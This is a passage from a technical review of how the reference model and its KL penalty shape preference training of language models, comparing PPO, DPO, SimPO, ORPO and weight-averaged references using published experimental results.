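Mixing in pretraining data worked better. The method adds a third term to the objective,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) + γ E[log π(z)],

where z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ is the weight of the new term. Like supervised fine-tuning, the new term minimises a forward KL from data to the policy. It is thus a second anchor, made of data instead of a model, and it covers inputs that the KL penalty never reaches. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more could reverse the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP at little cost in reward. The researchers settled on 27.8 for all sizes. They used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time.

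The mix made the models less truthful, perhaps because pretraining text contains many falsehoods. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest PPO model gave truthful and informative answers 52% of the time without the mix and 29% with it. At 175 billion parameters, the figures were 75% and 69%. The KL penalty was still needed with the mix, since human ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

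Later work has kept the extra term but sometimes computed it on different data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses the supervised fine-tuning examples, which may protect what the model learned from them but doesn't specifically protect abilities it learned earlier.

The swap to GPT-3 is good evidence that a pretrained reference doesn't by itself fix benchmark losses. It is much weaker evidence about variety or rare behaviour, because the researchers tested it on their smallest model and measured only reward and scores on two reading benchmarks.

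### How much supervised fine-tuning the reference should have

Developers can also keep the SFT model as the reference and change how they train it. Ouyang and colleagues compared SFT models trained for one or two epochs with 0%, 10% or 50% pretraining data mixed in. Each model served as both the starting point for PPO and the reference. Only the 10% mix stood out, and PPO's results otherwise seemed to depend little on the choice.

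More recent work on reasoning models finds larger effects. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then with GRPO. Training Mistral-NeMo-12B on the same examples for eight epochs instead of two gave better scores after supervised fine-tuning but visibly worse scores after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning substantially raised the score before reinforcement learning but lowered the score after it.

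A model's accuracy on single attempts was therefore a poor guide to its final performance. Kang and colleagues got better predictions from pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is correct. Among versions of Llama-3-8B trained for different lengths of time on different amounts of data, the rank correlation with final performance was 0.95 for pass@64 and 0.75 for single-attempt accuracy. Among versions trained on different selections of examples, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.69.

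Pass@64 is a rough measure of coverage, since it is high only when correct answers have a non-negligible probability on most problems. A reference chosen for its single-attempt score may have lost some of that coverage. However, the experiments varied the SFT model as a whole, so the starting weights alone could explain the result. A narrow starting policy would hurt GRPO even without a reference.

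The same caution applies to *PriFT* (2026), which uses the pretrained model to guide supervised fine-tuning. It compares fine-tuning methods as starting points for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with the same reinforcement learning settings for each. On Qwen3-8B-Base, its method reached an average accuracy of 47.65% over 16 attempts, about five points above the best baseline. The paper links this gain to greater variety in the model's samples. If that link holds, developers could retain some of the pretrained model's breadth while using an SFT model as the reference.

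A desired behaviour may not need to be common in the SFT model, as long as it hasn't disappeared. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) reports experiments on mixtures of examples with and without full chains of reasoning, including one in which only 5% had them. During GRPO, the models that had seen the smallest shares of full reasoning made the largest relative gains, and their responses grew longer. This evidence is again about starting points.

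### Cha and Cho's case against a distilled reference

Distillation may come closer to making a behaviour disappear. Developers often distil a model first and then train the small version on preferences, because this costs less and many good small models are publicly available. The small model then becomes the reference. Cha and Cho (2025) argue for the reverse order in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*. They rely on their earlier paper, *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, which found that distillation improves the quality of a model's typical samples but reduces coverage. If the large model seldom shows a desired behaviour, the small one may hardly show it at all.

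Cha and Cho identify two obstacles to recovering a behaviour lost in distillation. In what they call the sampling trap, a strong penalty keeps the policy near the distilled model, so it rarely samples the behaviour. In the learning trap, the policy does sample the behaviour, but the reward after the penalty is r − β log(π/π_ref), which falls without limit as π_ref approaches zero. They make a related argument for DPO.

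As they acknowledge, exact zeros are rare in practice, and above zero the penalty grows only logarithmically as a behaviour becomes rarer in the reference. Each time distillation makes a behaviour ten times rarer there, the ideal policy needs an extra reward of β ln 10 to compensate. This is 0.05 at β = 0.02, 0.23 at β = 0.1, and 1.6 at β = 0.7, the value in Cha and Cho's language-model experiments. However, a starting policy that shows the behaviour a tenth as often needs ten times as many attempts, on average, to produce it once. At the small coefficients common in RLHF, starting from a distilled model should therefore do more harm than using one as the reference.

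Cha and Cho's first experiment uses points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution is a mixture of eight equally likely Gaussian clusters, or modes, arranged in a 3 × 3 grid with the centre missing. They fitted a six-mode model to samples from it. They then sharpened the model's weights, so that the larger modes produced more of the training samples, and distilled it into a model with four or three modes. In their illustrated four-mode example, points from the two models were about equally plausible under the true distribution. But the average log-density that the models gave to true points fell from −2.01 to −2.96, because the smaller model had lost whole clusters.

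One corner cluster was the target, and the reward for a point at distance d from its centre was 10 exp(−2d²). In one pipeline, Cha and Cho trained the six-mode model on this reward, with its original version as the reference, and then distilled it into the small model. In the other, they distilled first and then trained the small model, with its own original version as the reference. They ran both pipelines with PPO, GRPO and DPO across a range of coefficients and training lengths, using 20 random seeds per setting.

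With PPO, aligning first gave higher rewards and put more probability on the target in nearly all settings, and its results varied much less between seeds. Distilling first often left the policy stuck early, and longer training didn't help. At β of 1 or more, distilling first sometimes covered the whole true distribution better, but the policy then largely missed the target. Limiting the final model to three modes made the distil-first runs even less stable. Aligning first also gave higher rewards and better target accuracy with GRPO and DPO.

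The odds rule suggests roughly how much of this the reference could have caused. Suppose that a distilled reference has lost the target but kept the neighbouring cluster, 1.5 units away, with its true spread. Its density is e^22.5 times lower at the target's centre than at the neighbour's. The reward is 10 at the target and about 0.1 at the neighbour, so the ideal policy favours the target's centre over the neighbour's only if β is below 9.9/22.5, or about 0.44. At β = 1, the reference alone could block the target, as the learning trap predicts. Well below 0.44, the ideal policy would reach the target even with this reference, so any failure there must have another cause, such as a starting policy that rarely sampled high-reward points.

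### The SmolLM2 experiment and what it leaves mixed together

Cha and Cho then repeated the comparison with SmolLM2, a family of small language models. They treated the pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model as the true distribution and trained a 360-million-parameter model on ten million of its samples, all generated from the prompt "The". They then trained a 135-million-parameter model on samples from the 360-million model, drawn at a temperature of 0.95, which slightly favours likely tokens. The 360-million model was the reference for the align-first pipeline, and the 135-million model for the distil-first one.

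For the reward, they trained another 135-million-parameter model on samples from the 360-million model at a lower temperature of 0.8. The reward rose with the text's likelihood under this target model up to a threshold, then fell, to discourage repetitive sentences. They also chose PPO checkpoints from before the spread of rewards dropped sharply, because after that the policy produced only a few near-identical sentences.

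With PPO, the align-first pipeline earned a higher average reward, produced text that was more likely under the target model, and covered more of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's distribution. Its results also varied less across the three seeds. Even before its final distillation, the aligned 360-million-parameter model had a higher reward and matched the target better than the finished distil-first model.

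That last comparison matters because the order of the steps could have helped the align-first pipeline. Distillation sharpens a model by concentrating probability on its common outputs, which are more likely to be the rewarded ones after alignment. The distil-first pipeline has no sharpening step after alignment. The 360-million-parameter model already led before distillation, so sharpening can't be the whole explanation, but that model was compared with one less than half its size.

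The design does not separate the effect of the reference from the effects of the starting weights and model size. Each policy started from its own reference, so policy and reference were both large in one pipeline and both small in the other. The Gaussian experiment has the same problem, since it compares six modes with four or three. A larger network might learn better from the same reward with any reference, or with none.

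The SmolLM2 target is also a poor test of rare behaviour. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 favours text to which the 360-million-parameter model already assigns high probability, and the distil-first policy was trained on samples from that model with a milder version of the same sharpening. Limited capacity doesn't explain why the distil-first pipeline did worse, because the target is itself a 135-million-parameter network and so a network of that size can represent it. The loss of a rare behaviour is not an obvious explanation either. The abstract of the paper's first version mentions "rare yet desirable behaviors". The abstract of the later ICML version, *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, instead refers to capabilities that distillation has pruned, which fits the Gaussian experiment better than the SmolLM2 one.

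Cha and Cho acknowledge that they used small models, a single prompt and a noise-free artificial reward. Their results support aligning before distilling, at least in these settings, but don't show that the reference causes the advantage. A direct test would start two copies of the 135-million model from the same weights and train them on the same reward. One run would measure the penalty from the 135-million model and the other from the 360-million model. The reference only scores text, so it can be larger than the policy if both use the same tokens. If the copy with the larger reference did better, the reference would be responsible. A second pair of runs, starting from the 360-million model with each reference, would show how much of the advantage came from the starting model and its size.

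## The reference model in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, without using a separate reward model or sampling from the policy. Like PPO, it uses a reference model, but in DPO the reference scores only the two responses in each pair of a fixed dataset, rather than responses the policy generates.

### From the optimal policy to the loss

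The reward-tilted reference gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned that formula round to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, and under the Bradley–Terry model only the gap between two rewards matters, so Z(x) cancels. If people preferred y_w to y_l, the formula assigns their choice the probability

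σ(β log(π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))).

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, π, and adjusts that policy to maximise the probability of the recorded human choices. The quantity β log(π/π_ref), which researchers call the implicit reward, then takes the place of a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions and for any reference model, every reward function can be written in this form for some policy, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

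Collecting the policy's terms and the reference's terms separately makes the role of the reference clearer. Let

m = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) and m_ref = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x).

These are the log-odds that each model gives to the preferred response over the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(z), with z = β(m − m_ref).

The number z is called the logit. Only m changes during training. The reference affects DPO only through m_ref, which is one number per pair, so a developer could compute these numbers in advance and then delete the reference. Two very different reference models would lead to the same trained policy if they gave the same log-odds on these pairs.

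The gradient of the loss is −β σ(−z) ∇m. Each step raises the policy's log-odds for the preferred response, with a weight σ(−z) that shrinks as z grows. When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, z is 0 for every pair, so each starts with a weight of 0.5 and a loss of log 2 (about 0.69).

### When the SFT model behind the data is unavailable

In the standard recipe, both responses in a pair come from the SFT model, which is also the reference. Many developers instead use public datasets, which often contain text from a model they can't obtain. Rafailov and colleagues advise them to fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the model that generated the data. They did this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, before running DPO on 170,000 dialogues with responses from an unknown language model,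 released by Anthropic.

The reference model doesn't seem to need to be the exact model that produced the comparisons. In the DPO paper's summarisation experiment, the comparisons came from a different SFT model with similar training, and DPO's summaries still beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, as judged by GPT-4.

Fine-tuning the reference on preferred responses makes it assign higher probability to text like that in the dataset, but does little to make it favour the better response in a pair. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred responses from Anthropic's data, and the log-probabilities of the rejected responses rose along with those of the preferred ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, fine-tuned several pretrained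 models in the same way and found no significant improvement in how often they gave the preferred response the higher probability. A reference trained this way will therefore give the rejected response the higher probability in many pairs.

### Fitting a pair without ranking it correctly

That disagreement matters because a positive z means only that the policy gives the preferred response higher odds over the rejected one than the reference does. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response odds of 1 to 1,000, and training raises the policy's odds to 1 to 100. At β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10 and the weight from 0.5 to 0.09. DPO now gives this pair little weight, even though the policy is still 100 times as likely to generate the rejected response as the preferred one.

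According to Chen and colleagues, the policy ranks a pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the reference's log-odds against the preferred response. If the reference gives the preferred response odds of 1 to 1,000, c is 6.9, and the loss must fall to 0.41 at β = 0.1 or to 0.001 at β = 1.

To see how often training gets that far, they ran DPO on Anthropic's data with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the fall in the loss came from pairs that were already in the right order. Substantial corrections came only later, when the model was overfitting.

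Chen and colleagues used the odds rule to calculate how often the policy that optimises the objective would rank pairs correctly for Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chat model. The median over a range of β was 99%, while the actual model ranked 42% correctly. So at ordinary values of β, the reference model doesn't prevent correct rankings, but training stops well short of the optimum.

Some of these errors reflect length more than quality, since people often prefer the longer response, which tends to have the lower total probability. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raises Zephyr's accuracy to 54%, still close to chance. It is also unclear how much ranking matters for the text a model writes. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's responses to a baseline's) rose together early in training. Once the policy had moved far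 from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

### Whether a poor reference starves the gradient

Cha and Cho make a stronger claim in arguing against distilled references. They argue that if the reference assigns almost no probability to the preferred response, z is large even when the policy's own log-odds are near zero, so the gradient vanishes and the pair barely changes the policy.

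The arithmetic is right for a policy at even odds, but training normally starts from a copy of the reference, which almost excludes the preferred response too. For that copy, z is 0 and the weight is 0.5, however extreme the reference is. The weight then falls as the policy improves, at a rate that depends on β. The table gives the weight that remains when the policy reaches even odds.

| Reference's odds for the preferred response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
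|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 1 to 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 1 to 10⁴³ | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

For odds of 1 to 1,000, z at that point is 6.9 at β = 1 and 0.69 at β = 0.1. The pair has almost no gradient left at β = 1, but keeps two-thirds of its initial weight at β = 0.1. Starvation is therefore a problem at large β, but it starts partway through training, and at β = 0.1 or below it occurs only when the reference is very lopsided.

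Such odds are common between whole responses of different lengths. For example, 143 extra tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give odds of about 1 to 10⁴³. A policy doesn't need to write a particular long answer as often as a particular short one, so a vanishing gradient on such a pair doesn't show that the model has failed to learn the behaviour.

Cha and Cho's description does fit a policy that starts from a different model than its reference. If the policy starts at even odds and the reference has odds of 1 to 1,000, the weight at β = 1 is 0.001 from the first step. In their experiments, however, each policy started as a copy of its reference. DPO also avoids part of the sampling problem they describe for PPO, because the policy doesn't have to produce a rare response by chance if the dataset already contains one. A dataset written by the distilled model probably wouldn't contain one,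 though.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call the same effect "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, m_ref is −3 and m has risen to −1, so the policy still favours the rejected response, but at β = 1 the weight has already fallen to 0.119. At β = 0.1 it would be 0.45, so the size of the effect in this example depends heavily on the choice of β.

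HyPO replaces m_ref with zero whenever the reference model prefers the rejected response, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. The weight on such a pair then drops below 0.5 only once the policy ranks the two responses correctly. This breaks the link to a single KL-regularised objective, because if two people disagreed about a pair, HyPO would use values of m_ref for their two votes that no single reference model could supply.

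A better reference reduces the number of affected pairs, but many remain. Yuan and colleagues measured m_ref for three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of responses scored by GPT-4. Even the best version, which had already had preference training, favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. m_ref is calculated from the log-probabilities of whole responses, so length probably explains part of that figure too.

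### How closely to hold the policy to its own SFT model

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) made the most careful early study of these choices in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two SFT models, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Tulu-2-7B (based on Llama-2-7B), on UltraFeedback. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to about 800 instructions with GPT-4's own. The scores are win rates in per cent, adjusted for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

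In the first experiment, each SFT model served as its own reference and only β changed. Ranking accuracy here is the share of validation pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

| β | Mistral-7B, score | Mistral-7B, ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B, score | Tulu-2-7B, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
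| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 used for Zephyr and Tulu 2. Ranking accuracy rose steadily as β fell. Chen and colleagues' condition predicts this, because a smaller β lets the policy correct a pair at a higher loss. The implicit reward ranked 72% to 78% of pairs correctly at every β, so a developer monitoring only that number would have missed the difference.

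The best models did not have the highest ranking accuracy. At β = 0.005, Mistral-7B's score fell by about four points and Tulu-2-7B stopped producing usable text. Liu and colleagues traced the instability to a small group of tokens whose probabilities changed enormously. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker lost the most probability, and outputs grew longer as β fell. A log-probability difference of −10, which they use as an illustration, makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. The DPO loss constrains only the sum of these differences over a response, so the probability of a single token can still change drastically.

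### Stronger references and "compatibility"

Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference while keeping each policy's initial weights the same, a comparison that Cha and Cho's design lacks. The two new references were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55 on the benchmark, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40. The table gives the best result over the values of β that they tried.

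| Reference | Score when training Mistral-7B | Score when training Tulu-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own SFT model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model helped when it was well matched to the model being trained. In both cases where it helped, the best β was 1, about 50 to 100 times the best value with the SFT model as the reference. This makes sense because staying close to the reference helps more when the reference is good.

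Much of Mistral-7B's gain may come from imitating the reference. Mistral-7B scored 18.74 even at β = 10, where a reward gap of 1 changes the ideal odds by only about 10%. At that β, a pair's weight is near 1 while the policy's log-odds are clearly below the reference's and near 0 once they are clearly above, so training mostly raises the policy's log-odds to the reference's level and then stops. The best Mistral-7B policy also scored just below the reference. A further experiment fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues started a new run from the original Mistral-7B, using their DPO-trained Mistral-7B as the reference. The reference scored 16.24 and the new policy scored 16.75. That reference had learned from the same pairs, so the new policy had little more to learn from it.

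The stronger reference sometimes failed, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because a reference must be compatible with the policy, perhaps through a shared architecture or similar pretraining data. They note that the two Mistral models share a base model and that Tulu-2 and Llama-3 both belong to the Llama family.

The evidence for this is thin. It covers only four combinations of two policies and two references, and the explanation came after the results. The Llama pair is not an obvious match either, because the reference is ten times the size of the policy and uses a different tokeniser (DPO permits this, since it needs only the log-probability of a whole response). Tulu-2-7B improved by 0.71 points with the Llama-3 reference, which is less than the standard error of about one point for a score near 11% on 800 prompts. Only the four-point gain for Mistral-7B and the failure of Tulu-2-7B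 with the Mistral reference are large enough to need explaining. With that reference, Tulu-2-7B produced degenerate text at every β of 0.1 or less.

Liu and colleagues ask for better ways to measure similarity, since the KL divergence between two models is hard to estimate. For DPO, an easier measure should be enough. The reference affects training only through m_ref, so a developer can compare m with m_ref on the training pairs before training begins. If compatibility is real, m_ref should differ from m in a recognisable way when the reference is a poor match for the policy. A cleaner experiment would compare two references with equal benchmark scores, only one of which shares the policy's base model.

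### Removing the reference

Deleting m_ref from the DPO loss leaves −log σ(βm). Liu and colleagues prove that this corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference. They compared this loss with DPO and with a third loss, which used the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt as its reference.

| Training of Mistral-7B | Score | Ranking accuracy | Average length |
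|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference, β = 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference that ignores the prompt, β = 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

The loss without a reference ranked the most pairs correctly, but it scored lower than DPO and its outputs were twice as long. It worked best at a β of 100, which makes a pair's weight drop almost to zero as soon as the policy ranks the pair correctly. The large β may have substituted for a reference by limiting how far training pushed each pair.

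The long outputs suggest that the reference model helps correct for response length, which has little to do with staying close to the SFT model. When the preferred response is much longer than the rejected one, its extra tokens lower m and m_ref by similar amounts, so subtracting m_ref from m removes most of the effect of length. Without m_ref, training has to raise the probability of long preferred responses just to offset their length.

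*SimPO* makes that correction directly. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide each response's log-probability by its number of tokens |y| and require a margin γ between the two responses:

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ).

Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight of a pair falls below 0.5 only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token is more than 0.5 higher than the rejected response's, which makes its typical token more than about 1.65 times as probable. How much a pair still contributes to training therefore depends only on the policy's own probabilities. In DPO, by contrast, they found that almost half of the training pairs with implicit rewards in the correct order still had average log-probabilities in the wrong order.

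SimPO needed length normalisation to outperform DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in the Mistral-7B base set-up. The full method scored 21.5, against 15.1 for DPO. Removing length normalisation lowered SimPO's score to 11.9 and led to long, repetitive text, while removing only the margin lowered it to 16.8.

ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues introduced, replaces the reference with data. Its loss is

−log P(y_w) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)),

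where P(y) is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, odds(y) is P(y)/(1 − P(y)), and λ is a weight of 0.1 to 0.25 in their larger experiments. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. According to *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), this term stops the policy from moving too far from the distribution of the dataset. It is the same kind of anchor as InstructGPT's pretraining mix, but made of preferred responses. The second term has a weaker theoretical basis. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) notes that the odds reward does not follow from a reinforcement learning objective in the way that DPO's does.

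SLiC-HF and RRHF, two early methods without a reference model, similarly combine a ranking term with supervised training on a good response (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). SimPO has no supervised term, but Meng and colleagues measured only a modest KL divergence from the SFT model. They credit this to a small learning rate, a varied dataset and the robustness of language models. The policy still stays near the SFT model because it starts there and training changes it little. Meng and colleagues warn that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking, though they saw no collapse with well-chosen settings.

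### Comparisons between the methods

Meng and colleagues tuned DPO, ORPO and SimPO separately and started all three from the same SFT models. The "instruct" models are released chat models, for which they generated new response pairs. These are the length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base, after SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
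| Mistral-7B instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B base, after SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO led by four to six points throughout, and ORPO trailed DPO. Hong and colleagues had reported that ORPO beat DPO, but they compared it against weak versions of DPO. With Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, their DPO run scored 0.78%, compared with 6.35% for ORPO. With Llama-2-7B, their DPO run produced text that they could not evaluate.

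Liu and colleagues show how far such rankings can depend on β. ORPO's published score of 14.7 is higher than the 13.42 they measured for Zephyr's DPO model, which used β = 0.1, but lower than the 16.25 from their own DPO run at β = 0.01. However, they chose that β by its score on the same benchmark, which slightly favours DPO. Better tuning of β doesn't seem to be enough to match SimPO. Their best DPO result with a stronger reference, 20.25, is close to SimPO's 21.5 from a similar starting model, but the two studies used different training conditions.

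SimPO also cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that computing the reference model's log-probabilities separately would remove DPO's memory disadvantage.

Research has since pursued both methods that eliminate the reference and methods, such as TR-DPO, that update it during training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) contrast the two in another survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. Two methods from 2026 keep a fixed reference but limit when it affects training. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO improves on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical requests. Sun's method (2026), from *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, penalises the response that the reference is most likely to write,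 but only while the policy ranks the pair wrongly. It beat both DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, with relative gains over the baselines of 5.3% on Llama-3-8B and 4.4% on Gemma-2-9B. As with SimPO and ORPO, the people who proposed these methods also reported the comparisons. The results are good evidence that standard DPO uses its reference poorly on pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, but weaker evidence about which replacement is best.

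## Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models to make a reference

A developer can also make a reference without further training, by averaging the corresponding weights of several fine-tuned models. The result is a single network of the usual size, so it takes no more compute to run than any other reference. The main test of this idea in RLHF is SALSA, which starts the policy from one SFT model and penalises its distance from the average of two. SALSA beat ordinary PPO in all nine of its published comparisons, but the margins were small and the two methods used very different values of β.

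### Why fine-tuned models can be averaged

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) named these averages "soups" in *Model soups*. The uniform soup of k models with weights θ₁, …, θ_k has weights (θ₁ + … + θ_k)/k.

A network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good networks can be useless. Wortsman and colleagues cite experiments by Frankle and colleagues, who trained pairs of ImageNet classifiers from the same random weights but showed them the images in different orders. The averaged network did no better than chance. When the two networks had shared part of their training, averaging them didn't reduce accuracy. Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model share all of its pretraining, which is probably why averaging them usually works.

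Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model of images and text, twice from the same pretrained weights, then mapped the error over the plane in weight space that contains the pretrained model and the two fine-tuned ones. The error formed a single basin, and its lowest point was not at any of the three models. Averaging two fine-tuned models helped more when the directions in which they had moved from the pretrained weights differed more. Changing the learning rate or the data augmentation could make these directions differ more than changing only the random seed.

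They then fine-tuned 72 versions of CLIP with different settings. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet and on five related datasets with unfamiliar kinds of image. The greedy soup adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out data doesn't fall.

| Model | ImageNet | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup of all 72 | 79.97 | 51.45 |
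| Greedy soup (5 models) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble, which averages outputs | 81.19 | 50.77 |

The gains on text were smaller. On four text classification tasks, the greedy soup of BERT models beat the best single model by 0.7 and 0.5 points on two tasks and matched it on the other two. Soups can also fail when some models were fine-tuned at a high learning rate, because those models may have left the shared basin.

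A KL penalty uses the reference's probabilities, so these matter as well as its accuracy. A network computes a score, or logit, for each token, then converts the logits into probabilities. If the logits change almost linearly along the line between two models' weights, the soup's logits are close to the average of the two models' logits, and its odds between any two tokens are close to the geometric mean of their odds. For example, if one model gives a token odds of 1 to 10 relative to another token, and the second model gives 1 to 1,000, the soup gives about 1 to 100.

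Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for how far the soup's loss differs from that of an ensemble that averages the logits exactly:

L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ (α(1 − α)/2) · (−L″_soup + c² E[Var(Δf)]).

Here α is the mixing weight, L″_soup is the curvature of the loss along the line between the models, Δf is the difference between their logits, and c is a constant that calibrates the soup's confidence. Positive curvature, as in a basin, favours the soup. The variance term favours the ensemble, but it is small when the two models are alike or when the soup is confident. SFT models that differ only in their random seed should be fairly alike, so their soup should behave much like an ensemble while needing half the compute to run.

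A soup can be more accurate without giving better probabilities, which makes it less promising as a reference. Wortsman and colleagues averaged 20 models that differed only in their seed and measured calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. The ensemble was better calibrated than its members, but the soup didn't have the same benefit.

### SALSA's change to PPO

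Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, applied this to RLHF. For each of three base models, they trained two SFT models on the same 200,000 dialogues with different random seeds. One supplied the policy's starting weights, θ_start, and the other, θ_other, was used only to make the soup:

θ_soup = (1 − α) θ_start + α θ_other.

In the main experiments, α was 0.5. The soup then served as the reference in the usual objective. The baseline, ordinary PPO, started from the same weights but used the starting SFT model as its reference. Both methods used UltraFeedback for the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Chegini and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, and the conference also lists it under the title *Model Soup for Better RLHF*.

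They argue that the usual penalty keeps the policy near one SFT model, while better policies lie between several. As evidence, they measured the average reward of various mixtures of SFT models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, before any reinforcement learning. For both Gemma-7B and Llama2-7B, the reward rose from either SFT model to a peak at the midpoint. They also trained three SFT versions of Llama2-7B and scored points on the plane through them. The reward was highest near the centre of the triangle they formed, was lower at its corners, and fell outside it.

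Nobody had trained the mixtures to score well on the reward model, so their higher scores probably reflect slightly better answers. This is a good reason to use the soup in some way, but it is weaker evidence about where PPO will end up, because the map shows weights and the KL penalty measures output probabilities. A policy's weights can move a long way with little change in its outputs, or move slightly and change them a lot.

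### Nine comparisons with PPO

Chegini and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare SALSA's responses with PPO's on three sets of prompts: MT-Bench, the 500 technical problems of Arena-Hard, and about 2,000 test prompts from UltraFeedback. Their adjusted win rate counts a tie as half a win. The last column gives the p-value of a two-sided sign test, which is the probability that a fair coin would split the comparisons at least as unevenly, leaving out ties.

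| Model | Prompts | SALSA wins | PPO wins | Ties | Adjusted win rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | MT-Bench | 29 | 21 | 110 | 52.50% | 0.32 |
| Llama2-7B | Arena-Hard | 102 | 62 | 335 | 54.01% | 0.002 |
| Llama2-7B | UltraFeedback | 477 | 447 | 1,075 | 50.75% | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 30 | 24 | 105 | 51.89% | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 109 | 65 | 326 | 54.40% | 0.001 |
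| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 497 | 401 | 1,102 | 52.40% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2B | MT-Bench | 37 | 14 | 109 | 57.19% | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard | 154 | 117 | 229 | 53.70% | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 174 | 147 | 1,660 | 50.68% | 0.15 |

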